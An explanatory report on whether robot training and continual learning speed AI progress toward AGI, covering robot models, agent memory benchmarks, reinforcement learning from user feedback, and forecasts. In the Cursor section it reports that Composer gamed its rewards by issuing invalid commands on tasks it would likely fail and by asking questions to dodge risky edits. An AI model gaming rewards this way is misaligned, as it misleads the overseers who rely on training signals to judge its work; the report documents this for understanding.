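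Part of the improvement in pointing may come from learning how to write the answer. Models express locations in different ways, for example as pixels or on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and a grader that expects one format can mark a correct location wrong. Published scores differ widely even for the same unmodified model. Yuan and colleagues report 64.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B on Where2Place, while *GEAR-VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 21.2. A score of 70 after training could therefore look like a new ability or a modest refinement, depending on which starting score is used. Yuan and colleagues also warn about inconsistent formats, and they released a common testing tool to deal with them. On that tool, Embodied-R1.5 beat its starting model by 14 points on pointing, 11 on planning and correcting a robot's actions, and 3 on understanding scenes.

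The planning gains are the most interesting for AGI, because planning matters in office work too. The 8-billion-weight version of Vlaser improved from 19 to 50 percent on EB-ALFRED, a test of simulated household tasks. But its training included planning data from similar simulated homes, so practice at household planning is enough to explain the gain. To support the claim that physical training improves general abilities, the same model would have to get better at tasks such as scheduling a building project or finding the right order for changes to a program.

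### How the method and order of training affect forgetting

Physical training harms a model's general abilities most when the model learns only to imitate answers in a narrow format. *Robot-R1* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to predict where a robot's hand should go next. One version learned to imitate the correct answers. Another wrote out its reasoning, chose among four answers and received a reward if it was right. The researchers then asked open-ended questions about similar scenes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 3.

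| Training | Movement | Spatial reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 0.58 | 1.40 |
| Direct imitation | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Reasoning with rewards | 0.76 | 1.51 |

This fits Shenfeld's finding that on-policy reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than imitation does. The version trained with rewards also did better on outside tests, including a relative improvement of about 31 percent on a robot manipulation test. Its planning score fell from 1.66 to 1.44, which could be noise because there were only 50 planning questions. Still, even reinforcement learning didn't clearly improve planning, the ability that would be most useful away from a robot.

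The order of lessons matters as well. Zhang and colleagues built GEAR-VLA on Qwen2.5-VL and taught it to understand spatial relations before teaching it to locate objects precisely. Reversing the order hurt four of five tests:

| Test | Understanding first, several runs | Locating first |
|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 82–85 | 78.7 |
| SAT | 64–72 | 70.7 |
| Where2Place | 60–70 | 57.1 |
| Refloc | 55–62 | 35.0 |
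| Affordance | 37–59 | 29.6 |

The researchers call this forgetting, and the largest relative losses are in tests of locating things, which the reversed version learned first. But simple overwriting doesn't explain why the BLINK score also fell, since BLINK tests reasoning closer to what that version learned last. The wide ranges in the middle column also show that other training choices matter a great deal. Because the original model's scores aren't included, the comparison can show which order preserves more, but not whether either order improved on the original model.

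GEAR-VLA also protects its language model from one part of its robot training. A separate network produces the smooth final movements, and the software stops the gradient from that network before it can change the language model's weights. This prevents fine-control training from causing forgetting in the language model, but it also blocks any lesson about cause and effect that fine control might teach and that would help with other problems. The language model does learn from a coarser version of the movements. Still, engineers who add this kind of barrier are treating fine control as a source of damage, and a model built this way is a poor test of whether movement improves thought.

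### Learning language through a child's eyes

Children learn to talk from far less language than chatbots are trained on, and they do it while looking at and handling things. If sight or touch makes them efficient, linking language to these senses in training could let AI learn even purely verbal skills from much less text.

Vong, Wang and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). They trained a small network on about 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, paired with the words people spoke at the time. The network learned to match many everyday words to pictures of the right objects. This is impressive given how little it saw, and suggests that a learner can connect words to things without much built-in knowledge. But the network learned from recordings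 and controlled nothing, like the kitten carried passively in Held and Hein's carousel, and it was tested on matching words to objects rather than on grammar, reasoning or conversation.

*Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas, 2023) bears more directly on speed. It compared how well language models learned words when trained with and without accompanying images. Images helped almost only when there was little text, and the statistics of the text sometimes cancelled out the benefit. This is evidence that grounded training can improve language learning, but it is discouraging for the claim about AGI, because the companies closest to AGI have huge amounts of text. Grounding might matter more to them if they needed to learn from scarce text, as with a rare language, or if better methods made more use of the images.

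None of these experiments showed that robot training improved mathematics, programming or planning in text, and most didn't test for it. The newer robot models, from 2025 and 2026, had only 2 to 8 billion weights. Their developers mostly wanted better robots, so they checked whether training had damaged general abilities rather than improved them.

### An experiment that could settle the question

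A laboratory could test for a benefit by continuing the training of four copies of one general model. All four would use the same amount of computation, and the first 80 percent of the data would be identical. Only the remaining fifth would differ:

| Copy | Last fifth of the training data |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | More text, code and mathematics |
| Robot | Camera images with the robot movements that followed |
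| Mismatched robot | The same images and movements, paired at random |
| Software | Screenshots with the clicks and commands that followed |

The laboratory would shuffle each copy's data so that the order of lessons didn't affect the result. It would then test all four copies on new problems in mathematics, programming, written planning and language, with no pictures and nothing about robots. If the robot copy beat the ordinary one, physical data would have improved general ability more than the ordinary copy's data did. If it also beat the mismatched copy, the benefit would depend on the link between actions and what the robot saw, not just on more varied data. If the software copy did as well as the robot copy, the benefit would come from action of any kind, as Ma and Narayanan's argument for grounding without a body implies.

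A second set of written questions should cover judgments about physical things that people make at a desk, such as whether a bracket will hold or whether a fall sounds serious. A model might improve on these without improving at algebra. That would be a narrower success than supporters of embodiment hope for, but it would still count as progress towards AGI.

The tests would have to be large. For two models that each get about half the answers right, with unrelated mistakes, the typical random error in the difference between their scores is:

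√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / number of questions)

With 1,000 questions, this error is about 2.2 points, so a gain like Embodied-R1.5's 2.8 points on MMMU could easily be due to chance on a test of that size. With 20,000 questions, the error falls to half a point. Giving every copy the same questions usually reduces it further. The laboratory should also repeat each training run several times, because two runs on the same data can produce models with different abilities.

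Final scores could miss a benefit that appears only when the model learns something new. To test for this, the laboratory could teach each copy an invented programming language and count how many examples it needed to write working programs. If the robot copy needed half as many examples as the ordinary copy, that would be stronger evidence for acceleration than a slightly higher score in mathematics.

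Giving each copy equal computation favors robot training, because an hour of robot data costs far more to collect than an hour of screenshots. A second version of the experiment should give each copy the same total budget, including the cost of its data. The laboratory should also use models of several sizes. Larger versions of PaLM-E lost less of their language ability, and the gains from physical training might also shrink with size if larger models had already learned the same things from text. A benefit that appeared at 3 billion weights and vanished at 300 billion would help small robots but do little to bring AGI closer.

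## Robots and software agents that learn from their own work

Most of the robots described so far learned from recordings that people had chosen in advance. Some companies now also train robots and software agents on what happens when those systems try to do a job.

### How π∗0.6 learns from practice

A robot that only imitates demonstrations makes small mistakes. Each one leaves it in a situation slightly unlike any in its training data, where it is likely to make a bigger one. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) gives these compounding errors as the reason why imitation can easily get a robot to succeed half the time but rarely every time. The company's remedy is a training method called Recap, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe in detail:

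1. Engineers pretrain a general model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso.
2. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times. During some attempts an operator watches and takes over by remote control when something goes wrong. People label each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene.
3. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until the task is finished.
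4. Engineers use these predictions to mark each movement as good or bad, then retrain the robot's model on all the recordings, with the marks as an extra input.
5. When the robot works, software always supplies the "good" mark, so the model produces the kind of movement that went with it.

The value function helps most when a failure has an early cause. Its predictions give each stretch of movement a score, called the advantage:

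Advantage = steps predicted before − steps taken − steps predicted after

Suppose the value function predicts 300 more steps as the robot reaches for the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee. Fifty steps later the robot has a firm grip and the prediction is 220, so the advantage is 300 − 50 − 220 = 30. If the robot instead grips the handle at a bad angle, the prediction might rise to 320, which gives an advantage of −70. Training then treats the grip as the mistake, even though the portafilter doesn't jam until later. Operators' corrections always count as good.

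Compared with a version fine-tuned only on demonstrations, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour on espresso and the hardest laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final models succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on everything except the hardest laundry item, a button-up shirt. One made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. Two other reinforcement learning methods that used the same recordings of T-shirt and shorts folding struggled to beat the demonstrations-only version, so the benefit of experience depends heavily on the learning method.

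The amount of practice varied with the task. For T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues ran two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections, after which the robots folded 50 percent more items per hour. In each of two rounds of box building, the robots made 960 attempts, 360 of them with an operator ready to step in. Output fell after the first round but was twice its original level after the second. If each attempt took ten minutes, one round of box building would take 160 hours of robot time. A new factory worker would surely need far fewer than 1,920 boxes to learn the job.

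Recap improves a robot through its own experience, but it isn't continual learning in the strict sense. In every round, engineers go back to the pretrained model and retrain it on all the data collected for that task, because continuing from the latest version made the model's behaviour drift. They also fine-tune a separate specialist for each task, so a robot learning to fold shirts can't overwrite its skill at making coffee. The experiments don't show whether the operators could have achieved as much by using the same hours to give extra demonstrations.

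### Updating a small network during practice

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (March 2026) describes a method that comes closer to learning on the spot. The large model's weights stay frozen while a much smaller network learns on the robot, updating hundreds of times a second. The large model passes the small network a compressed summary of its observations and a proposed movement. The small network learns to adjust that movement, with a penalty for straying too far from it.

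The company used this method for the most delicate part of each of four tasks, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw. Learning to plug in an Ethernet cable took 15 minutes of robot data, or two hours including the time to reset the scene. After training, the typical attempt lasted 66 time steps, compared with 228 for the large model alone and 146 for a person controlling the robot.

The robot learns very quickly, improving between attempts. Freezing the large model also protects its other skills. But the small network learns only the stage that engineers chose, and nothing it learns about Ethernet cables reaches the large model.

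### Laundromats, warehouses and the Pi API

In February 2026, π0.6, the standard version of the model, was folding laundry at a San Francisco laundromat on robots made by Weave Robotics. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) attributes the figure in its headline to Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence. The company's charts show autonomy as a share of total time, so remote operators were in control for about five minutes an hour. In a warehouse, robots from the company Ultra packed customers' orders for a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy, according to Physical Intelligence (2026).

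Engineers had fine-tuned π0.6 for these robots by imitation, the usual method, rather than through practice with Recap. The deployments still provide some evidence about learning from work, because Physical Intelligence compared versions of π0.6 with and without its partners' data in pretraining. Adding Weave's data cut repeated failures to grasp a garment by 42 percent and halved how often an operator had to step in. Adding Ultra's data raised the number of items packed per hour. Ultra's operators correct the robot when it gets stuck, and their corrections become training data for the next version.

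In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a similar process to other firms through an online service, the Pi API. According to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), a customer uploads recordings, starts a fine-tuning run on Physical Intelligence's computers and uses the resulting model to operate its own robots over the internet. The customer then studies the failures to decide what to record next. For example, if a robot can't handle inside-out shirts, someone records more demonstrations with them.

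One early customer, Almond, spent four days on this cycle, and its robot can now smooth the edges of spacers, small parts used to build the robot itself. That is quick for a new industrial skill. But people have to identify the robot's weaknesses, choose the data and start the training, and until they do, the robot will keep failing in the same way.

### Memory outside the weights

Most software agents that learn from experience do so without changing their weights. The simplest kind keeps its whole history in context. Others write notes to a file or search a database of past cases.

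*SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) describes a typical database for a programming agent. After each task, software stores a summary of the problem, the solution and the reasoning behind it, the tools the agent used, and whether it succeeded. The software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. When a new bug report arrives, it finds the closest past cases and puts them at the start of the agent's instructions. An agent that once traced a wrong delivery date to a time-zone setting could check that setting first when a calendar shows the wrong day.

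An agent that stores what it learns in external memory avoids overwriting its weights, but it can still forget. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, point out that only a few stored cases fit into the model's limited context, so old and new experiences compete for space. A useful lesson may still be in the database but never reach the model. Notes can also get worse as an agent rewrites them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) studies this by comparing notes written from all the agent's experience at once with notes revised batch by batch.

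### What Continual Learning Bench measures

A strong model may do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. To separate learning from existing ability, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system twice on the same problems, once keeping its experience and once starting afresh every time. The gain is the difference between the two scores as a share of the possible improvement, much as in *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning*. An agent that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have a gain of 25 percent.

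The benchmark covers programming, radio monitoring, disease outbreaks, databases, sales forecasting and poker. Each set of problems has a hidden pattern that the model couldn't have learned in pretraining. In the database test, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews, using a database with deliberately obscure labels and prices that are sometimes in cents and sometimes in dollars. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores higher the fewer it makes. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat some of the data, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

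The models date from December 2025 to April 2026. The scores in the table are averages over the six domains, on a scale from 0 (the level of GPT-5.4 without experience) to 100 (the maximum).

| Model | Memory | Gain (%) | Score (%) | Cost per run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4 | 22.3 | 30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9 | 19.0 | 38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2 | 3.5 | 31.5 |
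| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full history | 19.5 | 10.2 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 (retrieved memories) | 20.2 | 15.1 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6 | 6.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE (a playbook of lessons) | 8.6 | 4.6 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8 | 8.0 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full history | 16.4 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2 | −5.6 | 15.2 |

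All these systems learned something, but the best captured only a quarter of the possible gain. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than using dedicated memory systems. That holds for most of their comparisons, though Mem0 matched full history on gain with GPT-5.4. Gain isn't enough by itself to compare systems. Sonnet with a notepad gained 18.2 percent from experience, but it scored much lower than with full history because it did worse to begin with.

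The averages combine very different results across domains. Even the top-ranked system, which clearly learned in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, learned hardly anything in programming, poker or the disease studies, where coincidences in the data seem to have misled it. Agents also tended to form a wrong belief early and keep it after feedback contradicted it. When conditions changed, GPT-5.4 with full history retained almost no advantage from its earlier experience until it had practised under the new conditions.

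These scores don't establish a limit on what AI can learn, because newer models may do better, the maximum may be unattainable in some domains, and Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that changes a model's weights. But in October 2026, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a larger benchmark built around office-style work, again found continual learning to be a key challenge for agents.

### Do widely used models update their own weights?

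The closest thing to continual weight updates in a widely used product comes from Cursor, a company that makes programming software. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns signs of satisfaction, such as whether a user keeps an edit, into rewards, and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it hasn't become noticeably worse at anything. The cycle takes about five hours.

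In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest but could add up over many cycles. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, did nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on Cursor's own programming benchmark, scoring 63.2 percent against 64.8 and 64.3 respectively.

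Composer also found ways to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards.

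Composer's weights still change only in a separate training run, and every user gets the same new version. Anthropic's documents describe a slower version of this arrangement. According to its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' training and safety, tests showed that the model had become worse at some conversations about suicide. Anthropic mostly fixed this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of each conversation, and left changes in training to future releases. The system prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison quotes, describes recent export controls and states that the model knows of them "only from this notice".

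None of these documents shows a widely used frontier model changing its weights through use without a separate training run. However, they aren't evidence about Anthropic's internal experiments or about OpenAI's or Google's newest models. News from November 2026 suggests that the industry still considered this kind of learning unsolved. Inc. Russia reported that the start-up Trajectory had raised $45 million for a platform that retrains openly available models on feedback from a customer's staff. Its founders insist on keeping people in control of the process.

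According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which they gave an openly available model access to its own 27 billion weights and some graded mathematics problems, with training tools switched off. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits to its weights and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves.

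### How far the gains spread

It matters for the claim about AGI whether practice at one job makes a system better at others, and the robot results give little reason to think it does. Amin and colleagues measured each specialist on the task it had practised, and the Ethernet network has no other use. π0.7 did combine skills, but only because it trained on the specialists' recordings.

Software agents provide a more direct test, because researchers can control which past lessons an agent sees. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested an agent that repaired several families of programming errors over 12 rounds and stored the skills it learned. Sharing every skill across all families hurt performance, because an instruction that helped with one kind of error could mislead the agent on another. When the agent retrieved only skills from the same family, its average score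 rose from 0.713 to 0.816.

In a larger set of 27 paired runs with the tasks in random order, separate memories beat a shared memory by 0.063 and beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055. The shared memory therefore did slightly worse than the agent that never updated.

Agents reuse experience when later tasks clearly call for it. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Ohio State University, covers coding, online research and language reasoning. It compares sequences of tasks in which earlier code, evidence or ways of working are useful again later with ordinary sequences where this isn't guaranteed. This helps to separate learning from prior ability, because the researchers know in advance which experience should help and can measure whether it does.

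Differences between memory designs were clear on sequences of deliberately connected tasks. On ordinary sequences and held-out test tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent worse. The coding scores listed for Shu and colleagues' benchmark include 66.7 percent on a connected sequence and 44.5 percent on an ordinary one, but without matching scores for an agent with no memory, the gap could mean only that the connected tasks were easier.

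The connected sequences may be closer to a real job than the ordinary ones, since an accountant's second tax return closely resembles the first. Gains that stay within one job could therefore be valuable to an employer, but they would do much less to bring AGI closer unless agents could also tell which lessons apply elsewhere. Using each lesson only for the kind of task it came from avoids the harm from misapplied lessons, but it also prevents a lesson learned in one job from helping in another.

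## What AI has achieved without bodies or continual learning

Nobody has published a comparison of two leading models that differ only in whether one learned through a body or kept learning while in use. The closest substitute is the record of ordinary training, on which AI companies have spent enormous sums. The results of 2026 show how far that approach can go, but not how quickly the same money would have produced progress if spent on another approach.

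### A proof in 88 hours

One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. The proof uses a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to rewrite it in a form that a computer could check.

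The agents learned a great deal during the project, mostly by exchanging text. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message one another, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to this one and put that solution in their prompts. Later it used its programming tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and shared them with the others.

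The weights also changed partway through, when OpenAI switched the agents to a version of the model that had trained for longer. This was periodic retraining on a scale of days. OpenAI doesn't say whether the extra training used anything the agents had found.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, enough to fill the context of Gemini 1.5 Pro 65,000 times. No agent could have held more than a tiny part of that in context, so a lot depended on what the agents chose to pass on. Patel hopes that continual learning will let copies of a model pool their lessons. These agents pooled theirs in text, although nothing in the method preserved the lessons beyond the project.

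### New attacks on encryption

Much smaller projects have also produced new research. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. According to Willison (2026), Claude Mythos Preview worked for 60 hours at an estimated cost of $100,000. People intervened mainly to tell it that it shouldn't give up and that it should find something worth publishing. These messages may have kept it working, but they didn't teach it any cryptography.

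In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, which involve regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers relies on such problems being hard. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that, for lattices of a fixed rank, the algorithm's running time grows as n^O(log n), where n is a measure of the lattices' structure. Experts expected much faster growth. But the running time also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, and the attack poses no practical threat to current systems.

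### AI that leads AI research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" refers to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached level 5, full autonomy, in any area that Anthropic measured.

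Anthropic introduced new models between February and August, so the increase doesn't show that any one model learned on the job. It is better evidence that ordinary training can quickly make AI useful in open-ended work.

It is harder to tell how much this has sped up AI progress. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

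The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reinforcement learning for reasoning. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, so Anthropic may have benefited from the same technique later.

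Faster engineering speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller amount, because engineering is only some of the labour and researchers also need computing power for experiments. *My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

### Continual learning as one more algorithm

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, though Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that the largest could have taken more. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

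Continual learning would be another algorithmic advance, and it might add as much to AI's capabilities as reinforcement learning has. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5, which had the better pretraining result. Kaplan uses these cases to show how much reinforcement learning can add without better pretraining.

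But fast algorithmic progress also makes the alternative to continual learning stronger. If continual learning gave a one-off gain in efficiency that other improvements would eventually have matched, then:

Years saved = log(size of the gain) / log(ordinary improvement per year)

A fourfold gain would save two years if ordinary methods doubled efficiency each year, but only one year if they quadrupled it. The formula doesn't apply if continual learning provides an ability that ordinary methods never would, or if it permanently raises the rate of improvement. Patel's argument depends on one of these exceptions being true.

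Researchers don't know well how fast algorithms ordinarily improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates that seem to agree, with costs halving every six to eight months. It argues that they measure different things and that the two about training are misleading. Small experiments can also mislead, because some algorithms help more at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a continual learning method behaved like this, tests on small models would understate its value.

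Ordinary pretraining doesn't appear to have stalled. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that since early 2026 OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. However, capability scores haven't accelerated to match, and OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and training after pretraining, and that pretraining then began to improve again.

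### Are bodies and lasting learning bottlenecks?

This record could mean that AI needs neither a body nor lasting learning to keep advancing. For research mathematics, the Navier–Stokes proof shows that AI does not need a body. It comes close to showing the same for lasting learning, since the only weight changes came from a separate training run.

The other reading is that AI has advanced fastest where it can check its work and try again, as Patel argued, and that the remaining gaps are where supporters of embodied, continual learning would expect them. Proofs and attacks on ciphers fit this pattern. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 years of work between them, but no company could gain a century's experience of election campaigns by running many agents at once.

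In the same month that OpenAI published its proof, Figure reported that its robots finished only 56 percent of their chores in unfamiliar homes. This seems to fit the pattern, but people who doubt that AGI needs a body also expect robots to lag, since robot data is scarce and physical skills are hard. Most of Figure's success came from pretraining on video, so ordinary methods are narrowing the gap. And AGI in the cognitive sense doesn't require a robot that can make beds.

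Long-running office jobs are a better test because they need no body and attract plenty of investment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. That is two working days, whereas the six months Patel mentions for a new employee to become worth their pay is about 1,000 hours. The Navier–Stokes and HAWK projects lasted longer, but each had a fixed goal, and a failed attempt wasted only computing time. An office manager has to handle changing goals and can't retry last month's decisions.

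The small gains from experience on Continual Learning Bench point to a similar weakness. This evidence supports the argument for learning on the job, but not for adding a body.

Claude's share of Anthropic's own research grew very quickly, even though the work is uncertain and depends on a lot of company-specific knowledge. This is some evidence against the need for continual learning, but human supervisors may be supplying the memory and judgment that connect one task to the next. If a model with fixed weights could run research projects for months without that help, it would be hard to keep calling continual learning a bottleneck for cognitive AGI.

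### General ability may come first

Even if every AGI eventually learns continually and can control a robot, those abilities may result from general intelligence rather than cause it. Patel's own expectations in his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast partly support this view. He thinks practice on checkable tasks will first make agents competent enough to do real work, and that they can then start learning from that work.

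AI without a body could also do the research that makes continual learning possible. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that as AI takes on more algorithm research, capabilities may improve faster even without much larger training runs, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. Research on forgetting suits AI agents because they can do it entirely in software: they can train a network on a series of tasks, measure what it forgets, change the method and try again thousands of times.

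Agents could also build the simulations in which later models practise. Patel calls this "dreaming" and considers it speculative. His example is EfficientZero, a game-playing system that would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game if both had two hours to play. For every step in the real game, it plays dozens of simulated games. Simulating an office or a kitchen is much harder, but AI that writes better software should make it easier. AI can't yet do all of this by itself, and Anthropic says no system can fully design and develop its own successor.

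Robotics would benefit less, because physical trials take time however clever the researcher is. Suppose a robotics programme needs six years of design and programming, then four years of physical trials. AI that did the design and programming ten times as fast would cut the total from 10 years to 4.6. Most further gains would have to come from needing fewer trials or running more of them at once. Dario Amodei made the general point in a 2024 essay, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" (quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

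If AGI and continual learning arrive close together, it may be hard to tell which caused the other, though the order of events would help. If one company adopts continual learning while its models are still well short of AGI, and those models then pull ahead of similar ones on tasks they haven't practised, that would suggest continual learning sped up progress. But if AI agents work out continual learning after they already match people at most cognitive work, it will have come too late to speed up progress toward AGI.

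### Money, data and effort

Digital AI had large advantages from the start. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, vast amounts of text were digital, and most non-physical work had moved to computers. The world's supply of AI computing power has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, and developing a leading general-purpose model now costs billions of dollars.

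Individual results can be expensive too. OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the tokens used on all the problems OpenAI tried would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price.

Digital models have had far more resources, so their lead doesn't show that continual learning or robotics would be a poor investment. A company deciding what to fund next should consider how much progress the next billion dollars would buy. The hundredth billion spent on ordinary training could well buy less than the first billion spent on continual learning.

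But the imbalance is not entirely an accident of funding. Investors favoured digital models partly because they were improving quickly. Digital work also has the advantage of cheap data. Even with the same budget, a robotics company would have had to record most of its robots' movements, while the text for language models already existed.

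## Forecasts and the reasons they differ

Nobody has run the experiments that would show whether a body or continual learning speeds progress, so researchers and investors have to guess. Some have given dates, a few of which have already arrived.

### When AI will learn on the job

In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including emailing people for missing invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human". His example was an AI video editor that after six months would know his channel and audience as well as a human editor would. Patel saw no obvious way to build this, but he pointed out that the first GPT model had appeared only seven years earlier.

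People at Anthropic sounded more confident. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei saying in August 2025 that the company had "some evidence" that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nobody can score Amodei's remark because he gave no date, and Douglas's prediction is hard to score because he didn't define "satisfying".

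Ilya Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". If he is right, companies need new ideas more than larger training runs, and it is hard to predict when new ideas will come. Richard Sutton already has ideas that he thinks can stop models from forgetting. According to Sequoia Capital, his goal at Oak Lab is a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

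Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview that useful AI agents were a decade away. Many people misquote him, and the Dwarkesh Podcast titled the interview "AGI is still a decade away". The title isn't absurd, since AGI presumably can't arrive before useful agents do, but he didn't predict AGI for 2035. Transformer reports that he thought continual learning was "three or four or five" big papers from a solution, which could mean two years or fifteen. Ali Behrouz, whose Nested Learning might have been one of those papers, said he doubted it was enough.

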